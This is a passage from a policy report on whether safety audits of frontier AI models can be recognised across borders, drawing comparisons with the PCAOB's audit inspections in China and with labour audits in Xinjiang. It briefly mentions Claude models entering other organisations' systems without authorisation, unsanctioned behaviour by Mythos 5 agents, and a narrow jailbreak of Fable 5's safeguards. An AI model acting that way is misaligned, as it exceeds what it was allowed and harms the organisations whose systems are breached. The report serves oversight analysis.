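- controls inside the company that monitor what its models can do and whether they break into other systems;
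- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together in regular meetings.

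On 3 December, after meeting the signatories, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026). They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January. An auditor hired in December may have to begin before the standards for the controls it is auditing are in place. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The audit's value will depend on what the contract lets the auditor see and whether anyone outside the company learns the result.

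#### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. They must also disclose the extent to which they used third-party evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill. A developer that used no outside evaluator can therefore comply by saying so.

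OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as an emerging consensus. It proposes that Congress build on this consensus with a national law that overrides state laws on frontier safety. Under OpenAI's plan, a large developer would hire an independent auditor every year. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but could not block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

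Connecticut has gone furthest towards certification in the ordinary sense. In May 2026 it authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes, independent experts check whether products meet them, and companies that take part earn a signal they can show to customers. Virginia ordered a formal study of the same model that April. Fathom, which has spent two years promoting this approach, describes both in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

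US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Under the draft, CAISI would license private verifiers to oversee frontier models for catastrophic risk. A verifier that found a serious problem would notify the US attorney general and those of participating states, who could ask a court to stop or penalise the company. People disagree about whether governments should license private verifiers at all.

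Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter bill in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced model without taking part. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November. According to surveys that Uuk mentions, voters' concerns about AI and data centres were part of the reason, so the next bill may be different.

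### AISI and the network of institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has roughly the same role as CAISI in the United States. It is part of a government department, which funds its work, and it tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, often before release. If it finds that a model is dangerous, it can tell the developer, inform ministers and publish its findings, but it is not a regulator and cannot keep the model off the British market.

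Most of the leading developers AISI tests are American, and an agreement with a company does not protect AISI's access if that company's government forbids it. CAISI faces less of this risk because the government most likely to impose such a ban is its own.

Nine governments and the EU have tried to make their institutes' work comparable through an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The nine are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China did not join. The members have run joint tests in which several institutes examine the same model and compare results. The first used a version of Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone could download, so the institutes didn't need the developer's permission.

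That was a sensible way to learn how much results vary with the language or details of a test. But accepting another institute's result on a model one cannot examine is a bigger step, and members don't have to take it. No accreditor vouches for the network's members, and the network issues no certificates. OpenAI suggests that the network could eventually help governments assess whether agreed safeguards are working. It would need to be able to do that before a market state could rely on it.

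### ISO/IEC 42001

AI companies' certificates mostly follow ordinary business standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. A certification company, paid by the applicant, reads the documents, interviews staff and samples records. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification from Schellman, an American certifier.

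Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for the certifiers themselves, such as what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. The ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States accredited Schellman, which issued Anthropic's certificate. Accreditors in other countries accept the board's work under a worldwide arrangement run by Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. A hospital in Portugal could therefore have some confidence in a certificate issued by an American company it had never heard of, without any agreement between the Portuguese and American governments.

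This is the best-developed chain of recognition that any AI developer can use, but it provides very little information about models. An auditor can confirm that a company assesses risks systematically without finding out whether its newest model can break into a bank's systems. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has since reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The standard requires an organisation to have a process for handling such risks and to improve it over time. A company can meet that requirement and still have serious accidents, so these cases do not show that Schellman made a mistake.

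A company that lost the certificate might lose some contracts, since business customers often ask for it, but no frontier developer would have to withdraw a model.

### China's filing and security assessment

China requires approval before most chatbots open to the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require providers of generative AI services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial officials review the application and test the service before the national regulator decides. The company pays for the assessment, which it can do itself or give to an outside firm.

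China's technical requirements are unusually exact. In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued a document that requires a provider to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A second set contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95%. A third set contains at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some on Chinese politics and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5%. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

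In form, China's filing process is closer to certifying a model than anything in the United States. It has a written standard, an examination, a decision and a public list of approved services, and a provider that skips it can lose the right to operate. But the regulator is part of the state that sets political limits on the answers, and much of the test concerns forbidden content. A foreign buyer learns little from it about whether the model could help with a cyberattack or whether its weights are secure. The requirement applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that builds a model only for research or internal use does not need to file.

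Western methods of auditing would not transfer easily either. Brundage and colleagues note that China produces a good deal of frontier AI but lags in independent assessment. They acknowledge that their analysis mostly assumes developed, largely Western countries, and that they have addressed the technical obstacles to extending audits to China but not the cultural and political ones. Their focus on models with private weights makes the proposal fit China even less well, because many leading Chinese developers publish theirs. This is a considerable limitation, since US–China verification is one of the main uses of the proposal's highest level.

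### Does any certificate cross a border?

None of these schemes gives a frontier model a safety certificate that other governments have agreed to accept. ISO/IEC 42001 has arrangements for cross-border recognition, but its certificates cover management systems rather than models. China's filing covers the service that people use, but it is valid only in China. A notified body's certificate will be valid in 27 countries, but it will cover a product that may contain a frontier model, not the model itself. The institutes' findings can reach more countries than any of these because anyone can read a published report, but a government that welcomes the findings may later ignore them.

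OpenAI has asked for common standards that would let an audit in one jurisdiction count in another. The Code of Practice, the Accord and the American bills could each supply part of those standards. At present they use different auditors, who answer to different people, and the Commission has no particular obligation to consider the findings of an auditor hired under the Accord.

| Scheme | Access | Independence | Recognition | Consequence |
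|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified bodies | Good on paper, though a product maker may not have the model itself | Fair: bound by law to be independent, paid by the provider | Good, within the EU | Strong once the rules apply, from December 2027 |
| European Commission evaluation | Good on paper; the requests so far have sought information | Good towards companies; the Commission is also the enforcer | EU only | Strong: fines, restriction or recall |
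| Evaluators under the EU Code of Practice | Fair: the company arranges it | Weak: the company chooses and normally pays | Fair: helps to show compliance in the EU | Fair: the Commission can follow up |
| CAISI agreements | Fair: before release, but voluntary | Good towards companies, weak towards the US government | No duty on anyone to accept the findings | Weak: cannot block release |
| White House Accord auditors | Unsettled: no common method | Weak: the company hires the auditor | None assured | Weak: no legal penalty |
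| California's SB 53 | None required for outsiders | None required | Little: companies publish their own accounts | Fair: penalties for breaking the disclosure rules |
| AISI agreements | Fair, but dependent on foreign companies and their government | Good towards companies, weak towards the UK government | No duty on anyone to accept the findings | Weak: cannot block release |
| Network of institutes | Weak: each member relies on its own | Mixed: the members are government bodies | Fair for methods, none for certificates | None |
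| ISO/IEC 42001 | Fair for management records, little for models | Fair: accredited certifier, paid by the applicant | Good across borders, for management systems only | Weak: mainly lost contracts |
| China's filing | Fair: documents and tests of the service | Weak: the state sets the test and decides | China only | Strong: no lawful public launch without it |

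## What happened to outside testing when the United States asserted control in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from providing its two newest models to foreigners without a licence. In September, according to press reports, it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The June order is well documented, but most of what the public knows about the September request comes from unnamed officials.

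### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It required several departments to build a classified set of tests for models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The departments also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers.

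A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order does not mention foreign evaluators. A foreign evaluator that wanted to examine a model before its public release would presumably have to become one of these partners, so it would need the US government's agreement and would get access after the government did.

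Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that an executive order could create a licensing regime only if it enforced powers from an existing law. Export control is such a power, and the Commerce Department used it ten days later.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. The public got Fable 5, with filters that block most requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity work.

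In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a way round the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A British minister later told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

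On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The department uses this type of letter, known as an "is informed" letter, to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular items. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

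Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

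The administration thought Anthropic was taking a real failure too lightly. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly argued in three phone calls that the bypass did not let people use the model without its guardrails, but he did not persuade the officials.

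Anthropic objected to both the standard and the procedure. It said that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had preceded the order and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). His testimony supports the complaint about procedure, though the government could still have been right about the risk.

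The European Commission responded within two days. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports that the Commission objected to an order that locked Europeans out. Lutnick had made no exception for allies, so a hospital in Lyon formally needed the same licence as a foreign army. But equal treatment alone would not have given Europe's testers anything to test, because Anthropic's shutdown applied to American and European customers alike.

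### Foreign staff at private evaluators

The June letter extended export control to people who only used the models. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply. If it does, even the most basic outside test can need a licence when a foreigner runs it.

A hypothetical evaluator in California employed four American researchers and one Canadian. From 12 June, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the Canadian use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even within California, unless she was a permanent resident. Anthropic described the ban as covering "any foreign national", but the letter used the term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents under the export rules. The letter did not bar her American colleagues, but they would also have lost access when Anthropic switched the models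 off.

On 26 June the Commerce Department partly relaxed the order. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the controls still applied to every organisation the administration had not explicitly approved, and Fable 5 remained restricted. The Canadian could resume work on Mythos 5 without a licence only if the California evaluator was on the list.

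Anthropic described the approved recipients only as "a set of US organizations" and did not say whether any of them was an evaluator. An evaluator based in London could not have been among them, even if all its staff were US citizens.

When the government approves employers, an evaluator doesn't have to sort its researchers by nationality, but the government decides which evaluators can do the work. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that evaluators have already begun to lean towards national-security bodies and will need more access as models become more sophisticated. A government list of approved employers gives them another reason to stay close to officials.

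### How the controls ended

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had worked with officials to train a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests.

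Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Trump's order of 2 June had stated that it did not require approval.

The only outside testers Anthropic named as having examined the new filter worked for CAISI, part of the department that had imposed the controls. Anthropic reported that they found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". AISI had helped to test the original safeguards, but until 30 June Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it test the new filter. A British hospital that wanted to know whether the filter worked had to rely on Anthropic's summary of the US government's opinion.

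### Who chooses the partners?

OpenAI came under similar pressure. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release, according to a single source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI then said it would limit new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests. The restricted phase lasted two weeks.

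In July, CNBC cited two unnamed people in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of organisations that receive their most capable hacking models (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts could be accurate, because the government could let companies set release dates and still insist on choosing who gets the models early.

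By early August, the departments had finished the framework Trump ordered in June. Officials went through it with companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, according to three sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies would see the details, so American allies would have to guess at them.

De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release and keep their test methods secret. She objects that developers cannot tell which models the review covers, how long it may last or how to appeal. She points out that the United States has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the strength of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. About 100 organisations had early access when she wrote, and the government had not published the criteria for choosing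 them. Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

De Mooy expects that companies may advertise having completed the government's review. A foreign buyer would have trouble using that claim, because it would not know what the model had passed. It also could not count on CAISI to explain, because days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Later in the summer, the AI Security Institute still published at least one joint assessment with CAISI, which concluded that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

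### AISI and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September, but AISI did not get access. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI while giving access to similar American organisations, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

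AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, sent a letter about this to Liam Byrne, the MP who leads the Commons committee on business and trade. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes from the letter.

Parliament had found it hard to learn about AISI's work. On 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that his committee had asked to meet the institute in July and had waited almost two months for a reply. When a parliamentarian asked in January which companies had given AISI their latest models before release, the minister responsible replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the subject (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). If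 AISI does not normally say which models it has, it is hard for outsiders to tell when it has lost access to one.

Later in September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Mint. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

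There is a reasonable case for such a policy. A model that can find unknown flaws in common software gives whoever has it first an advantage, and AISI is part of another government. The US may want time to repair its own systems before anyone abroad learns how to attack them. But Britain runs much of the same software, and its systems stay exposed while it waits. Whether the delay makes the two countries safer overall depends on how quickly the US shares what it finds.

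The official's claim about "every" model is also hard to interpret. AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, and Astra shortly before its release in September. If the policy was that Americans test first and allies second, Astra may have cleared the American review in time. Officials may also have treated the two companies differently, or Anthropic may have made its own decision about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to Bloomberg's reporting in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

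On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said Britain had worked with the US government and the developers to "retain" access before release, through meetings that included a gathering of AI companies hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the Telegraph described this as a White House reversal after lobbying by Narayan. The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

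| Claim | Evidence for it | What the companies have said |
|---|---|---|
| The US required a licence to give foreigners Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | The letter itself, which Bloomberg published | Anthropic confirmed it |
| The White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 | One unnamed source in Axios | OpenAI said it was complying with government requests |
| Partner lists need government approval | Two unnamed sources of CNBC; a White House official disputed it | The Next Web quotes no confirmation |
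| AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 at its release | De Zoete's letter | Anthropic said only US organisations had it |
| The White House asked both companies to make AISI wait | Two unnamed sources of Politico, one of them a US official | Neither replied to ITPro before publication |
| That request caused AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 | LBC states it as fact, without giving a source | Anthropic gave AISI no reason |
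| AISI is testing the latest models | Narayan's speech, which names only Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated |

Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, and Politico's report had not named Google. The announcement therefore does not show that AISI received Mythos 5.1 or the models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September.

### What would have happened to a certificate?

No outside body had certified any of these models, so the United States had no certificate to undo. But suppose a British certifier had been responsible for Anthropic's models throughout the summer and required to repeat its checks.

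The certifier would have lost access within hours on 12 June. This would have done little harm for most of the shutdown, because almost nobody could use the models either. The harm would have been greater in September, when American organisations were using Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, and nobody outside the United States could examine it. The certifier would have had to suspend its judgement or rely on an American body's.

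Its recognition would also have been in doubt. The Commerce Department acted three days after a launch that followed thousands of hours of testing, some of it by the US government itself. The department did not necessarily contradict the testers, since nobody had found a universal jailbreak and Anthropic had warned that narrower ones would probably exist. But they had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak must be before anyone withdraws a model, and without one, a certifier can pass a model and a government can recall it on the same facts. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would consider, among other things, how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.

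AISI's independence could suffer too, because its access came to depend partly on ministers' diplomacy. That gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing Washington or the companies Washington favours. It has shown no sign of holding back so far. Shortly before its exclusion from Mythos 5.1, it published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5, which Anthropic can't have welcomed. ITPro does not suggest that the account led to the exclusion. A private certifier could be just as frank, but it might not have a minister to argue for its access afterwards.

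The largest difference was in the consequences. A letter from the Commerce Department made two models unavailable worldwide, whereas Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a test by AISI. A developer in this position has much more reason to satisfy the US government than to wait for a foreign tester, even one it respects.

### How much harm did it do?

The documented damage to AISI is small, with only one model that it certainly missed. It tested GPT-6 Astra at about the time it was shut out of Mythos 5.1, so a general ban at that point seems unlikely. Its work with CAISI on Kimi K3 shows that the two institutes were still cooperating after the June order. If the White House did tell companies to make AISI wait, it seems to have relented within weeks.

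But the exception was important because Mythos 5.1 was the version with fewer filters, which made an outside opinion on its hacking risks especially useful. The joint work on Kimi K3 is weaker evidence than it looks, since anyone can download that model's weights and AISI did not need American permission to study it. Even a few weeks' delay can defeat the purpose of testing a model before release. Narayan spoke six weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched. If AISI received the model that day, it could still have found faults, but Anthropic's partners would already have been using it.

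The recovery also depended on circumstances that few certifiers could reproduce. Britain is a close American ally with the best-funded government testing institute, and its king was willing to host the companies. Even so, Narayan did not claim to have secured a lasting right, and said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The British government is spending £1.6 billion on its own AI capabilities, including £500 million for British AI companies. That may one day give AISI a powerful domestic model to test, but the United States would still not be obliged to let AISI examine American models.

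## Can the threat of losing a market make a state admit auditors?

Britain relied on diplomacy to keep its access to American models. A state where foreign companies do business can also threaten to shut them out until their government admits inspectors. The United States did this to China, which had kept American inspectors from seeing accounting records for more than a decade. China let them in less than two years after Congress passed a law that would otherwise have removed Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

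### Why American inspectors wanted Chinese audit papers

Investors rely on an auditor's opinion that a company's accounts are fair. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to check the auditors. Its inspectors pick some of an accounting firm's audits, question the staff and read the working papers, which record what the auditors tested and what they found. Any firm that audits a US-listed company must register with the PCAOB and accept inspections, wherever the firm is based.

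Most governments allowed inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, which inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but some objected. According to the law firm Skadden (2021), the usual obstacles include data protection laws, state secrecy laws and "gatekeeper" laws that let an auditor hand over its papers only through a local regulator.

China's objections rested mainly on secrecy and sovereignty. Its laws required companies to keep business records in China and limited foreign access to them, as *The Accountant* explains. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) restricted American access to audit papers on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Both objections had some basis, since an audit file for a state-owned oil company might contain details of reserves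 or government contracts, and officials of one state cannot carry out inspections in another without its consent.

In August 2020 the CSRC, China's securities regulator, said it had never prohibited accounting firms from giving working papers to overseas regulators, according to CGTN's *China securities authority* (2020). Caixin Global's *China urges frank dialogue on cross border audit reviews* (2020) reports that the CSRC had also proposed joint inspections repeatedly since 2019. But since March 2020 China's Securities Law had required official approval before anyone sent securities documents abroad, so regulators could keep working papers in China by withholding approval.

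### An agreement without a penalty

The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed a memorandum in 2013 that let them exchange audit documents for investigations but did not allow cross-border inspections, according to FM magazine's *Pact enables US, Chinese regulators to co-operate on enforcement* (2013). The CSRC could refuse to hand over "sensitive information" and decided case by case what was sensitive, according to Mondaq's *Implementation of the MOU entered into between US PCAOB and Chinese regulators*.

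The PCAOB (2013) later said, in a notice added to its announcement of the memorandum, that Chinese cooperation had "not been sufficient". A pilot inspection programme began in 2016 but soon reached an impasse over access.

The United States also tried punishing the auditors. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets and oversees the PCAOB, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for withholding papers. The firms said Chinese law left them no choice. Four settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. The penalties did not affect the Chinese government, which was the only party that could change the law.

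### The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that its staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which works in three steps:

1. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign government's position prevents it from inspecting or investigating audit firms completely.
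2. The SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms.
3. If this happens three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in the companies' shares.

Congress later shortened the period to two years. The ban applies to any jurisdiction that blocks inspections, although the Act's disclosure rules refer specifically to the Chinese Communist Party. Even a company with honest accounts can escape the ban only by changing auditors or persuading its government to cooperate. This gave every large Chinese company listed in New York a reason to press Beijing for a deal.

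In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that China was blocking its inspections. It reported that 15 of the affected firms had signed audits over the previous 13 months for 191 companies with a combined worldwide value of about $1.9 trillion. By September 2022 the Congressional Research Service put the value of Chinese companies traded in the United States at about $1.3 trillion, or 2.5% of the American market. Losing the listings would have hurt China much more than the United States, so Beijing had reason to take the threat seriously.

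The Congressional Research Service judged that the Act had probably prompted China to negotiate. The timing supports this. In April 2022 the CSRC proposed to drop its rule that Chinese regulators must lead on-site inspections. But China also had other reasons to want foreign capital that year, when its property developers were defaulting.

### The 2022 protocol and the first inspections

The two sides signed a Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) from that day, the protocol let the board choose which audits to inspect without consulting Chinese authorities, see complete working papers and keep what it needed, and question everyone involved. The SEC did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request. China Justice Observer's *China and US sign audit oversight cooperation agreement* (2022) reports that the CSRC presented the deal as reciprocal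 and equally binding on both sides. Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (2022) reproduces the CSRC's answers to reporters that December, which describe the inspections differently from the American account.

| Issue | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB alone decides | Both sides plan inspections after thorough communication |
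| Working papers | Complete, with "view only" procedures for sensitive material | The Chinese regulator passes them on, after treating some personal data |
| Interviews | Direct access to all relevant staff | Chinese officials take part and assist |

Both accounts could be accurate. Chinese officials could have passed every page to the inspectors and sat through every interview without interfering. But their presence might still discourage a witness, and a regulator learns what the inspectors are interested in if it handles the papers first. The vague wording may have helped, because the PCAOB could tell Congress that it had complete access and the CSRC could tell Beijing that it had kept control.

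The PCAOB tested the agreement before accepting it. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November to inspect KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) of 15 December says that staff chose from the kinds of audit China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies. They began with five audits and added three as they learned more. They also twice asked the Chinese authorities to transfer batches of documents, to test whether the authorities would meet the deadlines, and the authorities met them. On 15 December the board withdrew its findings of obstruction.

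China had meanwhile reduced what inspections could reveal. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. As a result, the PCAOB would eventually be unable to inspect their future audits.

In inspection reports published in May 2023, the PCAOB identified serious deficiencies in all four of the audits it had examined at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In each case the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. The companies' accounts were not necessarily false, and the board had selected audits partly for their risk, so the rates are a poor guide to the average Chinese audit. But investors had relied on this work for years while nobody in the United States could check it. Later in 2023 the board sanctioned three firms based in China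 and four individuals, with fines totalling $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

### Where access stands in 2026

American inspectors still work in China. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched an inspection in Shanghai in October 2026 and met senior Chinese regulators in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that he was the first head of the board to visit mainland China since the protocol, and describes continued complete access as the key to cooperation. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no findings of obstruction in effect at the end of 2025. The board must reconsider the question at least once a year.

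US officials are less sure how good the access is. SEC chair Paul Atkins told a Senate committee in February that new PCAOB members would evaluate whether the access was "robust", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). Roland (2026) writes in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* that they would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In October, China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) noted that American scrutiny of the agreement was increasing.

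The threat may also be weakening. Nasdaq has tightened its listing rules for companies based in China, and its analysis found that 143 of 151 would not have qualified under them, according to The Business Times' *IPOs of tiny foreign firms nearly vanish in US after pump-and-dump crackdown* (2026). A trading ban is no threat to companies that cannot list anyway, but it still threatens the large ones already listed in New York, which account for most of the money.

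Access also does not ensure that inspectors will be strict. In August 2026 the PCAOB reported improvements at the four largest American firms that one commentator found astonishing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises the possibility that the results are too good to be true. If the board has become more lenient, China could keep its side of the agreement and investors would still get less protection than they expected.

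### Why auditors left Xinjiang

Labour auditors visit factories to check pay, safety and whether people work there freely. Clothing brands use the auditors' reports to reassure customers. In Xinjiang, a region of western China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, several auditing organisations concluded they could not audit factories credibly.

In September 2020 Bureau Veritas, TÜV SÜD, RINA, Sumerra and Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production told the Wall Street Journal that they would not provide labour audits in Xinjiang. Three of them had previously carried out or commissioned such audits in the region, according to the report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*. The Trusted Professional attributes the decision to a heavy police presence that made independent inspection almost impossible. Auditors had also been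 detained, according to The Week's *At least 5 organizations say they won't help brands audit supply chains*.

The audits that did take place were hard to believe. *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (2020) describes a clothing brand that said its inspection had found no forced labour and no government role in supplying workers. Journalists had linked the brand to a factory owned by Huafu, whose training manager told Chinese media that the government was sending workers.

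Social audits have trouble finding forced labour even where auditors face fewer obstacles than in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *Social audit reforms and labor rights ruse* (2020) reports that ELEVATE, which had conducted more than 10,000 social audits, acknowledged in 2019 that they were not designed to detect forced labour. In Xinjiang, an auditor might also depend on a state-assigned translator, and a worker who told the truth could be punished after the auditor left.

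By leaving Xinjiang, auditors protected their credibility. A favourable report from there would have given brands an excuse to keep buying, and might have made customers doubt the same auditor's reports from Vietnam or Portugal. A coalition quoted in the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Coalition Calls on Industry to Cease Audits in Uyghur Region* made this argument about a later audit that Volkswagen commissioned. It called the audit absurd and said that nobody could conduct an independent audit in the region without government oversight.

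But by withdrawing, the auditors gave up whatever they could still have learned on site. They also left factory owners who used no forced labour without a way to prove it, and made room for less careful competitors. Firms that leave can also lose business elsewhere in China, since it is one of the largest markets for certification, according to The Wire China's *Crisis of Confidence* (2022). The same article describes the forced closure of Verité, an American labour-rights auditor, in 2021.

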